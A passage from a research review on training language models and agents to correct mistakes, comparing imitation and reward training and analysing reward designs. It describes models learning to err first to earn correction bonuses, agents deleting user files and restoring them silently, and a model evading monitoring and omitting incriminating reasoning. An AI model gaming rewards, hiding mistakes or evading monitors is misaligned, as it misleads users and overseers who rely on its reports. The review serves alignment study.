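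Reinforcement learning also depended on the model it started from. It failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, because the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not score. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules.

Later work attributes much of the difference to the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces the memorization largely to training prompts that never vary. When the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training data to try to close the gap in models that handle images.

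The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that reinforcement learning usually gets several attempts per problem while SFT gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 correct solutions did worse, but it came close with 39,000 and matched reinforcement learning once they added 98,000 wrong solutions. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the training text came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

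This weakens the claim that imitation can't generalize, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since most of the text in the best mixture came from a model already trained with it. The benefit of wrong solutions is also surprising after DRIFT, which did better by almost ignoring them. Hou and colleagues suggest that a wrong solution can still contain useful steps.

After SFT on the larger model's solutions, Qwen scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options, where guessing should score about 10%. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers, so some of the apparent failure to generalize may not be a failure of reasoning.

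### Does reward preserve more of what the model knew?

Correction training is less useful if it damages the model's other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this with a design that separates two differences between SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions in four ways:

| | No penalty for wrong answers | Penalty for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
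| Current model's own answers | Less forgetting | Less forgetting |
| Answers from outside the model | More forgetting | More forgetting |

The source of the answers affected how much the model forgot, but the penalty made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model forgets more the further its outputs on the new task move from those of the original model. Training a model on its own answers keeps that distance small. Consistent with this, SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. In a small image-recognition task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the distance caused even less.

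Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute reduced forgetting to training on the model's own data, though they found that distance from the original model did not always predict forgetting. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when they collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

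Stored answers may therefore be riskier for old skills than for learning to correct. DRIFT uses stored answers and, in step 4 of its derivation, replaces the KL divergence that reinforcement learning minimizes with the one that SFT minimizes. Chen and colleagues simulated old and new skills as separate peaks and found that minimizing SFT's divergence lost more of the old skill. Mu and colleagues did not measure forgetting directly, but unweighted SFT cut Llama's five-attempt score on MMLU-Pro from 62.0% to 57.4%, while it was 62.6% with DRIFT. DRIFT's weights may have prevented some of the damage.

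### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested each source of mistakes with each training objective and measured how well the model corrects itself. Such a test would give copies of one model the same problems, compute and number of samples. The first answers, both right and wrong, would come from the learner as it trains, from the learner before training, or from another model. The learner would write all the second answers afresh. For each source, half of the copies would learn to imitate the right second answers, and the other half would learn from rewards that also penalize wrong ones. Researchers would then count how many of its own wrong answers each copy corrects and how many of its right answers it makes wrong.

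The three views predict different patterns of repair, provided that the second answers are good enough to learn from:

| Mistakes | Objective | Reward is essential | The learner's own mistakes are enough | Well-made traces are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, current | Imitation | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Learner, current | Reward | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Learner, stored | Imitation | Weak | Weaker as the model changes | Strong |
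| Learner, stored | Reward | Weak | Weaker as the model changes | Strong |
| Another model | Imitation | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Another model | Reward | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Some existing results contradict each view. DRIFT worked with stored mistakes and no online rewards, and Mistral learned from Llama2's mistakes, but SCoRe lost nearly all its gain when trained on stored first answers. Mistral trained on a stronger model's corrections, and DRIFT's models were told when they were wrong, while SCoRe's model had neither advantage. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole test twice, once with second answers from a stronger model and once with the model told when an answer is wrong.

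The test would need to be large. If the benefit of reward differed between two sources of mistakes by as much as SCoRe raised the repair rate on MATH, detecting that difference would take roughly 1,400 wrong answers for each copy, about twice as many as detecting SCoRe's improvement.

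## Does rewarding corrections encourage first mistakes and needless changes?

A model rewarded for turning wrong answers into right ones could learn to make a mistake first so that it has something to fix, or it could learn to change answers that were already right. Either behavior would make reinforcement learning a less attractive way to teach correction.

### When a first mistake pays

SCoRe's progress bonus seems as if it should encourage mistakes on the first attempt. With α = 10, the second attempt earns 11 points for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model that maximized total reward across both attempts would get the first one wrong and then correct it.

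Whether training teaches this depends on how much of the second attempt's reward also counts toward the first. Call that share γ, the discount factor. The total reward credited to the first attempt is then

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

The credits below follow from the reward that Kumar and colleagues published, although they do not work them out themselves:

| First answer → second answer | γ = 0 | γ = 0.8, α = 10 | γ = 0.8, α = 1 |
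|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −7.0 | 0.2 |

In the middle case, a wrong first answer that the model then fixes gets almost five times as much reward as a right one that it keeps. Even a model that never changed a right answer to a wrong one would gain by answering wrongly first if it could fix more than about 20% of its mistakes. It should be able to fix deliberate mistakes more often than that, because it already knows the right answer.

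SCoRe avoids this incentive by setting γ to 0, so the second attempt's reward never counts toward the first.

Kumar and colleagues tried the version in the last column, and it collapsed. When the second answer is right, a right first answer earns 1 − γα more credit than a wrong one, so a wrong first answer earns more once γα exceeds 1. With γ at 0.8, that happens when α exceeds 1.25. Their version was just below that threshold, and they report no runs above it. It is therefore unclear whether any bonus could prevent collapse without rewarding mistakes when the first attempt shares in the second's reward.

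SCoRe's own results show no sign of deliberate mistakes. On MATH, its first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

### Models that learned to err first

Other rewards have encouraged mistakes on the first attempt. Ding and colleagues' vision-language model learned to make mistakes it could then correct. Similarly, when Cho and colleagues rewarded small programming models only for the improvement between attempts, r₂ − r₁, training often increased the difference by lowering r₁.

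Their method, CoCoS, therefore gives the first answer some weight of its own:

R = (r₂ − r₁) + 0.5r₁ = r₂ − 0.5r₁

This reduces the incentive without removing it. With rewards of 1 and 0, correcting a mistake still earns 1, while keeping a right answer earns only 0.5. But the small models corrected too few mistakes to exploit this. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected about 20% of its wrong answers on MBPP and kept about 96% of its right ones. At those rates, a wrong first answer earns 0.20 on average and a right one earns 0.46. If the reward were the plain difference between the two answers' scores, they would earn 0.20 and −0.04. These figures are approximate because CoCoS rewards the share of tests that a program passes. A model that learned to make easily fixed mistakes could still earn more reward by making them.

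After CoCoS training, Qwen's first answers were right 45.0% of the time, within 1.4 points of the best competing method, and revision added 9.2 points. Cho and colleagues also tried giving the first answer a weight of 1, which cancels r₁ from the formula, but the model then failed to learn to correct its answers. A weight of 2 made training unstable.

SCoRe's first stage has another safeguard, a penalty that keeps first answers close to the base model's. Cho and colleagues found that this penalty made training collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They think this happened because the model's two answers were nearly identical, so limiting changes to the first also limited changes to the second. Training was stable when they removed the penalty or fine-tuned the model beforehand to give two different answers.

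### Other ways to share the credit

Ignoring the second attempt's reward when training the first gives the model no credit for a flawed first attempt that leads to a better one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and improve programs for graphics processors. To reward failed programs that led to fast ones, they credited each attempt with its own score plus a discounted sum of later scores, with a discount factor of γ = 0.4.

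This is much safer than adding γ to SCoRe's reward, because nothing subtracts the earlier score. Without a bonus (α = 0), the formula above becomes r₁ + γr₂, so a better first attempt always earns more if the second stays the same. The incentive to make first mistakes arises when a reward both subtracts the first score and credits the result to the first attempt.

Baronio and colleagues compared four reward schemes and chose the one that gave weaker first programs but improved most over eight turns. They tested the final model against one trained on single attempts, and each wrote 128 programs per task. When all 128 were first attempts, the final model's best programs averaged 0.65 times the speed of the standard implementation, against 0.70 for the model trained on single attempts. With 16 runs of eight turns, the figures were 1.10 and 0.85. The models received the results of running each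 program, so this was externally informed correction.

A developer can also give a smaller reward for correct answers reached in later turns. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a constant reward for reaching the right answer with one that halves at each turn. The halving reward reduced the average number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate. Under this scheme, a deliberate first mistake reduces the reward, but there is no specific incentive to learn correction.

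*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) changes which outputs are compared rather than the reward. The method trains each part of an output only on that part's reward, and compares the second part with others that followed the same kind of first part.

Suppose a model makes eight pairs of attempts at a problem. Four pairs start and end right, and four start wrong, of which one ends right. The average reward for the second attempt is 0.625. Measured against that average, a right answer kept and a mistake corrected both score +0.375. If the method instead uses separate averages for second attempts that follow right and wrong first answers, the kept answers score 0, the correction scores +0.75 and the failed corrections score −0.25. The correction is then reinforced most strongly without a bonus, and a wrong first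 attempt earns no extra reward. Pavlenko and colleagues also apply the method to two-attempt mathematics, but in their main tests models solved a problem and then stated their confidence, so those tests are only indirect evidence about correction.

### Does the bonus favor changing answers?

SCoRe's bonus does not encourage needless changes, because its penalty for spoiling a right answer is as large as its reward for fixing a wrong one. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and revising them all would fix 2 and spoil 16. Under SCoRe's reward, the second attempts would score 80 points if the model left every answer alone and −74 if it revised them all. If the reward instead gave 11 points for a correction and none for a spoiled answer, revising would score 86 points, even though accuracy would fall from 80% to 66%.

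The results agree with the arithmetic. On MATH, SCoRe greatly reduced the share of right answers that Gemini spoiled. In Cho and colleagues' MBPP tests, Qwen spoiled about 14% of its right answers after supervised training with ReVISE, and a separate corrector model, also trained with supervision, spoiled the same share. After training with CoCoS, the share was 4%. In these experiments, needless changes were more of a problem for supervised training than for rewards that penalized them.

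These models were responding to a neutral instruction to look again. Users and other AI systems can put more pressure on a model by arguing for a particular wrong answer.

### Right answers under challenge

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with their own implementation of SCoRe, using α = 10 and three training runs per model. First-answer accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks, rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. The other trained versions of Gemma reached about 37%. Half of SCoRe's training keeps first answers close to the base model's, which may explain the gap.

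They describe the rewards as per turn "with no discounting across turns", which could mean that each attempt gets only its own reward or that the first attempt gets full credit for the second. In the second case, the first attempt would earn 11 points if it was wrong and then corrected, but only 2 if it was right and then kept. First answers improved, so any incentive to start with a mistake did not dominate.

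They then tested the models on 327 questions, with arguments from 17 challengers. The challengers were 15 outside models, a frozen copy of the base model, and the tested model itself. In the table, "accuracy only" means reinforcement learning on single answers, and Self-Disagreement is Abbasloo and Cheng's own method:

| Model and training | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Reached the right answer after a right challenge | Final accuracy |
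|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy only | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, base | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, accuracy only | 21.1% | 92.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

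SCoRe made Qwen slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer and Gemma slightly less likely. This is only weak evidence that rewarding corrections makes models abandon correct answers, because training on accuracy alone had a similar or worse effect. In one accuracy-only run, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when challenged rose from 31.8% to 38.9%, even though its first answers improved.

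The test also differs from SCoRe's training, in which the model never had to weigh an argument for another answer. The results show that learning to revise in response to a neutral instruction doesn't teach a model to withstand a bad argument. Abbasloo and Cheng measured only first answers and answers after a challenge, so we can't tell whether their version reproduced SCoRe's gain under its usual instruction.

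### Training against the model's own objections

Self-Disagreement gives the model practice with such arguments:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, whether it is right or wrong. It doesn't see the reference answer.
3. The model returns to its first role, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer.

Training adjusts the first and third steps but never rewards the opposing argument. Apart from penalties for unreadable output, the reward is

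R = β·c_S + 0.4c_V + c_T − 0.5·cap − 0.5·stub

Here c_T, c_S and c_V are 1 if the first answer, the final answer and the judgment, respectively, are right, and 0 otherwise. "Cap" is 1 if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. "Stub" is 1 if the first answer is wrong, the challenge is right and the final answer is still wrong. The weight β is normally 1, but 2 when both the first answer and the challenge are wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer itself.

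If the judgment matches what the model does, the rewards are:

| First answer | Challenge | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps its answer | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Gives in | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts the challenge | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps its answer | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Finds the right answer | 2.4 |

This whole reward also applies to the first answer, so the balance between rewarding corrections and rewarding right answers that are kept matters more than in SCoRe. Correcting a mistake earns at most as much as keeping a right answer, and usually less. Abbasloo and Cheng had reason for this caution, because models in their own experiments had learned to give worse first answers and then correct them. They don't report the size of the effect or which reward caused it.

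They therefore checked that first-answer accuracy did not fall during training. Accuracy could rise even if the model made some errors deliberately, so the comparison with accuracy-only training is more informative. Across the nine benchmarks, Qwen's first answers were right 55.6% of the time with Self-Disagreement and 54.1% with accuracy-only training. For Gemma, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%. They also checked whether the model copied the challenger. Its final answer matched the challenger's 69.3% of the time when they rewarded only the first answer, and about 40% when they also rewarded the judgment.

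Opposing arguments also helped when another model wrote them. Self-Disagreement, in which the model being trained writes the opposing argument, raised Qwen's accuracy after a challenge by an average of 5.9 points across the nine benchmarks. The gain was 5.1 points when a larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the argument. It was only 2.7 points when a fixed passage of vague criticism replaced the argument, so the content of the argument mattered more than who wrote it.

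### The price of keeping right answers

The trained models kept about 89% of their right answers but refused many corrections they should have accepted. Training lowered Qwen's success rate after a correct challenge to a wrong answer from 84% to 53%, and Gemma's from 93% to 55%. Final accuracy rose partly because the test favored models that kept their answers. When Qwen and its challenger disagreed and one of them was right, it was usually Qwen.

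Abbasloo and Cheng also gave every version the same first answers and challenges. In this test, Self-Disagreement raised the share of right answers Qwen kept by 36.0 points but lowered its success after right challenges by 25.7 points. At those rates, the training helps only if Qwen's answer, rather than the challenger's, is right in more than about 42% of such disagreements. The threshold for Gemma is about 32%. The training can reduce accuracy when the challenger is very strong. When GPT-5.6 Sol challenged Gemma, final accuracy was 72.3% with Self-Disagreement and 76.3% without it.

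Training did more than make the models less likely to change their answers. When Abbasloo and Cheng told the base Gemma model to keep its answer unless the challenge proved it wrong beyond doubt, it still kept only 30.9% of its right answers. They also biased its final answers toward its first ones until it switched as rarely as the trained model. The average of its success rates after incorrect and correct challenges was still 7.0 to 10.4 points below the trained model's. An earlier method, persuasion-balanced training, did less well on this measure, leaving Llama-3.1-8B's average almost unchanged. The model kept 15.1 points more of its right answers, but its success rate after correct challenges fell by 14.7 points.

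Developers can adjust the trade-off between keeping right answers and succeeding after correct challenges. Raising the weight on "stub" from 0.5 to 2 lowered the share of right answers Qwen kept from 89.4% to 84.1% and raised its success rate after correct challenges from 58.3% to 64.8%. Requiring a judgment without rewarding it gave nearly the same results, 83.2% and 65.9%. Rewarding correct judgments therefore mainly made Qwen less willing to change its answers. Most of its improvement in telling good challenges from bad ones came from training against arguments with a reward for the final answer.

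Self-Disagreement did little to help Qwen correct its mistakes when it wasn't given the right answer. When both its first answer and the challenge were wrong, Qwen found the right answer 4.3% of the time after training, up from 3.5%, even though the reward for the final answer was doubled in these cases.

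## What the results imply for agents that must recover safely

Most of the experiments so far concern answers, which a model can replace without side effects. When Gemini changed a right answer to a wrong one, the only effect was a lower score. Actions differ from answers in ways that make recovery harder to teach and score.

### How an action differs from an answer

An agent that retries an action starts from whatever state its first attempt left behind, whereas a model that revises an answer replaces it. If an agent deletes a directory that has no backup, no second attempt can fully correct the mistake. The advantage in DAgger's guarantee likewise depends on mistakes that an expert could repair. Retrying can also add to the damage, for example by sending a payment twice.

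Feedback from the environment often doesn't reveal an agent's mistakes. A call with a missing argument produces an error message, but a command that deletes the wrong directory runs normally and usually prints nothing, so the agent finds out only if it checks or if a later step needs the missing files. Hu and colleagues' desktop agents often went many steps before an error became visible.

A correct final state can also hide harm done along the way. If an agent posts a confidential file in a public channel and then removes it, people may already have read the file, and the user needs to know that. A model can fix its algebra without mentioning it, but if an agent restores a directory without telling the user, the user has no reason to check the restored files or restrict the agent's permissions.

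OpenAI investigated real deletions of this kind in July 2026, after a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had removed users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said the deletions happened most often when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can touch. By his account, the model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a report from the founder of an AI startup, who stopped the process himself after the agent had deleted most of the files in his home directory. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI responded by steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards. Those measures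 make such deletions rarer, but they don't teach an agent what to do after one.

### What the reward has to cover

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete a directory of temporary files, and the agent might delete the project's data directory by mistake. A snapshot of the disk exists, so it could restore the data. In every case below, the agent also finishes the cleanup it was asked to do. The numbers are illustrative. The second scheme gives 1 point for a correct final state, subtracts 0.5 for the wrong deletion and adds 0.2 for an accurate report of it:

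| What the agent does | Reward for the final state alone | Reward with a cost and a credit |
|---|---|---|
| Never deletes the wrong directory | 1 | 1.0 |
| Deletes it, restores it and reports | 1 | 0.7 |
| Deletes it and restores it silently | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deletes it and carries on | 0 | −0.5 |

If the reward depends only on the final state, the agent has no reason to avoid a deletion it can undo, or to mention it. If the test checks only whether the temporary files are gone, the agent also earns the full reward by continuing without undoing the deletion.

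The cost and the credit can't take just any values. Call them c and b. If b is larger than c, the agent earns more by deleting the directory, restoring it and reporting than by never touching it, which is the incentive to err first in a new form. There is a second condition, because the training system can charge for a deletion only if it finds out about it. Suppose that a report always reveals the deletion, and that a log of the agent's actions reveals an unreported one with probability q. Then:

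- restoring and reporting earns 1 − c + b
- restoring silently earns 1 − qc on average

The agent scores higher by reporting a deletion than by hiding it only if b is greater than (1 − q)c. With the values in the table, the log has to record more than 60% of unreported deletions. If the training system relies entirely on the agent's own account, q is 0, and any b large enough to reward honesty also rewards deletion. The log must therefore be independent of the agent. The training system should also check each report against the log before giving credit, or the agent could earn points by reporting things it hadn't done.

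An agent may also have too little incentive to prevent rare mistakes. Suppose it can avoid the wrong deletion by checking the path first, but the extra time lowers its reward by 0.01 points. If it would otherwise make the mistake once in 1,000 runs, preventing it raises the average reward by at most 0.0015 points, even if the agent would never have restored the directory. An agent that maximized its reward would skip the check unless a wrong deletion lowered its reward by more than 10 points or the mistake was more common in its training tasks.

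### Which steps get the credit

Even a good reward for a whole run can reinforce a wrong step within it. For example, eight runs of the cleanup task might include six that never touch the data directory, one that deletes and silently restores it, and one that deletes it and carries on. If only the final state counts, the average reward is 0.875. A method that compares each run with the average then gives +0.125 to every step of the run with the silent repair, so training makes both the wrong deletion and the restoration more likely.

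With the penalty included, that run scores 0.25 below the average. Training therefore makes both the deletion and the restoration less likely, because both steps are assigned the run's score.

*C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often training gives positive credit to bad steps. Its agents answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and a detector marked malformed tool calls and repeated searches. In one PPO training run that rewarded outcomes, 29% of the tokens in the marked passages (18,460 of 63,511) received positive credit. Some tokens in these passages kept receiving positive credit even as the bad steps became less common. Under another algorithm, GDPO, which also penalized the agents' runs for bad steps, those steps did not become consistently rarer.

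Their method, C³, leaves the reward alone and corrects the credit just before the model is updated. If a token in a marked passage has positive credit A, the method replaces it with

−κ · s · A

where κ is the model's average confidence in the tokens of that action and s is the severity of the fault. Negative credit stays as it is, and so does the credit for every step outside the marked passages. In the cleanup example, if the model was 90% confident in its deletion command and s is 1, the credit for the deletion changes from +0.125 to about −0.11. The restoration keeps its +0.125.

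C³ raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 47.8% to 50.2% with PPO and from 48.4% to 49.2% with GDPO. About two-thirds of the gain with PPO came from one set. When Jian and colleagues instead used the detector's signals as rewards for a turn or for the whole run, results did not consistently improve. The corrected faults waste effort but do no damage, and a program can easily spot them. In a sandbox, a program could also spot a deleted directory, but it would have more trouble spotting a message sent to the wrong customer.

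A developer can also separate the steps by starting several runs from the moment just after the deletion, much as Tang and colleagues had their model revise one shared program eight times. All the runs then carry the same penalty for the deletion, so it cancels out when they are compared. Suppose four of eight such runs restore the directory and report it, two restore it silently, and two carry on. Under the second scheme in the table, their average reward is 0.35. Reporting scores 0.35 above that average, silent restoration 0.15 above, and carrying on 0.85 below. Training therefore reinforces silent restoration too at first, because the runs that carry on lower the average. Once seven of the eight runs report and one restores silently, the silent run falls 0.175 below the average. The deletion is part of the prompt in these runs, so training on them doesn't make deletion more likely.

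### Starting from flawed reasoning

The most direct evidence that a model can learn from a bad start it didn't write comes from safety training. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first showed that a bad start easily misleads a reasoning model. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe replies to 67.8% of harmful requests. When they began its reasoning with 200 words written by a less safe model, the share fell to 47.6%.

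RECAP is a reinforcement learning method that starts some of the model's responses with flawed reasoning. The reasoning begins with an unsafe passage from another model for half the harmful requests, and with reasons to refuse for half the harmless ones. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the reply, and the reward depends only on the reply. Training updates cover only the text the model wrote, so it is not trained to produce the flawed passage. The other requests and all the mathematics problems start normally.

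For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

| Training | Safe replies to harmful requests | The same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | Safe replies to jailbreaks | Helpfulness score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 80.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0 |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9 |

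Ordinary reinforcement learning and RECAP used the same requests, so their difference in results comes from the flawed starts. The benefit also carried over to jailbreaks, where nobody interfered with the model's reasoning during the test. It lasted even when an attacker repeatedly interrupted the model and reinserted the unsafe passage. After three rounds, 97.4% of RECAP's replies were safe, compared with 69.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

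The experiment doesn't show that rewards were necessary. Peng and colleagues don't say that their SFT runs included practice at recovering from flawed starts, and earlier research had already succeeded with supervised examples that turn from a harmful opening to a refusal.

Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to recover from flawed starts written by other models. Starts from a small Llama model worked almost as well as those from another Qwen model. The trained model replied safely to 89.9% of jailbreaks with the Llama starts and 90.7% with the Qwen starts, compared with 80.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that models don't have to practise on their own mistakes, at least when they write their own recoveries and are rewarded for them. Unsafe reasoning may be a favorable case, however, because harmful plans look much the same whichever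 model wrote them, while algebra mistakes vary from model to model.

When every harmful request in training came with a flawed start, the model did not learn to begin safe reasoning by itself, and it was less safe than when a smaller share of them did. Longer starts generally helped more, up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Training with safe starts worked less well than training with none, presumably because the model could earn its reward just by continuing them.

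For an agent, RECAP resembles learning to abandon a bad plan before acting on it. The model might decide, while it is still thinking, not to run a deletion command. That would prevent many accidents, but it gives the agent no practice at dealing with a directory that has already been deleted.

### Recovery from failed tool calls

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* moves from thoughts to actions. It trains small models on their own failed tool calls in three steps:

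1. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it.
2. A program picks out the failed calls and adds an error message to each one. For badly formatted calls, the message follows fixed rules. For other mistakes, a separate model writes it, with access to the right call but under instructions not to reveal it.
3. The model makes eight new attempts from just after the error message, and a second update compares them with one another.

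The most recent failures come first, so the model practices on mistakes close to its current ones. The second group also helps when all eight original attempts failed, because the model learns nothing from attempts that all receive the same reward.

On a set of multi-turn tool tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 42.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 46.8% with the added practice. The paper separates success without any error from recovery, which it defines as eventual success after at least one error. The recovery rate rose by 5.7 points and the rate of success without errors by 1.75 points, so the model learned something about recovery and also made fewer mistakes. Extra training does not explain the gain, because ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of updates scored 41.8%.

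Much of the benefit depended on informative messages. When every failure got the same general message, the score was 44.0%. An agent that deletes the wrong directory gets even less help, because it sees no message.

In one example from the tests, a file had moved. The untrained model kept repeating calls that could no longer work, and the model with ordinary training invented an option that the command doesn't have. The model trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file before trying again. The same habit of checking the disk before acting would also help an agent discover a missing directory.

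Most of these errors were failed calls, so trying again was safe, and the test allowed up to 20 retries for each error. The reward measured how closely the call matched the right one and gave no credit for telling the user about a failure. An agent trained this way could learn to keep trying when it should stop and ask.

### Recovery from harm

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do after it has caused damage. Its test, BackBench, has 50 tasks on a Linux desktop. Each begins after something has gone wrong, such as exposed personal data or a malicious program the agent started, and gives the agent 15 or 50 steps to deal with it.

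Li and colleagues first asked people to compare written recovery plans and explain their choices, then drew from the explanations eight qualities that people cared about. Some concern the repair, such as its speed, thoroughness and risk of new harm. Others concern the user, namely how well the agent communicates and whether it leaves the user a choice. In 1,130 further comparisons, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. Communication mattered more in tasks such as granting access to systems or supporting people's mental health, and less in running social media accounts.

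They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 recover in three ways. In the first, it acted directly. In the other two, it wrote ten plans and carried out the one selected by either GPT-4.1, which was given the list of eight qualities, or a small model trained on the human comparisons. People compared recordings of the results, and ratings fitted to their choices imply that they would prefer the small model's selections to direct action 67% of the time, and GPT-4.1's selections to direct action 61% of the time.

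In one BackBench task, the scenario was that the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information to a company's general channel. The agent deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team still had access, shared the file in the right channel, and told the people concerned what had happened. This is close to the full definition of safe recovery, except that the agent didn't have to notice the mistake, because it was told that there was harm to repair. The agent also didn't cause the harm during the test, and it was trained only to select plans, not to recover.

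The objective that Li and colleagues define scores everything the agent does from the harmful state onward, so a reported repair can be scored differently from a silent one. But because scoring starts after the harm, the objective doesn't distinguish an agent that never deletes the wrong directory from one that often does and recovers well. For training, it would also have to include a penalty for the deletion.

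Human preferences are also an uncertain basis for setting the size of the rewards. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because people often favor quick repairs, a reward model trained on their preferences could also undervalue a report that takes the agent extra time.

### What developers train coding agents to do

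OpenAI's published training on safe recovery mainly teaches agents to avoid destructive actions. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they encountered the user's edits. So during reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions telling the agent to ask the user about conflicts, and built a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes. OpenAI used a similar test for GPT-5.5.

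The simulated user makes a rare and dangerous situation common in training, but the reward depends only on whether the changes survive. If the check covers only the final files, a model that reverts an edit and then restores it would get the same reward as one that never touched it. The model that reverted the edit would get no reward if the check covers every step. Reporting the mistake earns nothing in either case. A reward for leaving things alone can also make an agent too cautious, as when SFT taught models to stop changing their answers. Developers therefore need to test whether the agent still makes the changes that users ask for.

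Newer models avoid more of these mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. OpenAI changed many things at once, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it's unclear which kind of training helped. Fewer flags also provide little evidence about what Astra does after a mistake.

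According to the same document, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. A training system that reads the model's reasoning to find unreported mistakes could therefore miss more of them as models improve. This would lower q and weaken the model's incentive to be honest. Records of what happened to the files don't depend on what the model writes.

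### Too few mistakes to learn from

A capable agent rarely makes dangerous mistakes, so developers have few examples to train on. Suppose it makes one in every 1,000 runs. If developers have it attempt 10,000 tasks eight times each, those 80,000 runs will include about 80 dangerous mistakes.

The agent will recover safely from few of those 80 mistakes. Before training, the model in Hu and colleagues' study noticed the error in 19.9% of the failed runs it took over. At that rate, the agent would notice about 16 of the 80, and it would not repair and report all of those. Reinforcement learning would therefore start from a handful of successful recoveries, whereas Hu and colleagues trained on more than 8,500. Even if the agent recovered from every mistake, collecting that many would take 8.5 million runs.

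The dangerous mistakes are also spread too thinly across tasks for the agent to learn much from them. If mistakes occur at random, the expected number of tasks with two such runs is only about 0.3 out of 10,000. Training methods that compare runs of the same task would therefore almost never compare a good recovery with a bad one. The shortage gets worse as the agent improves. If training makes dangerous mistakes ten times rarer, the next 80,000 runs would contain only eight.

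The easiest way to get more mistakes for training is to insert them. A developer can delete the wrong directory in a sandbox, add the command to the agent's history as if the agent had run it, and let the agent continue. Every run then contains a mistake, and a program has an exact record of it. RECAP's results are encouraging, but inserted errors hardly helped in Wu and colleagues' supervised experiments, and models often treat mistakes in their own text differently from the same mistakes elsewhere. Inserting too many errors is also risky. An agent that finds a disaster in half its training runs may learn to expect one, and then raise false alarms or undo correct work.

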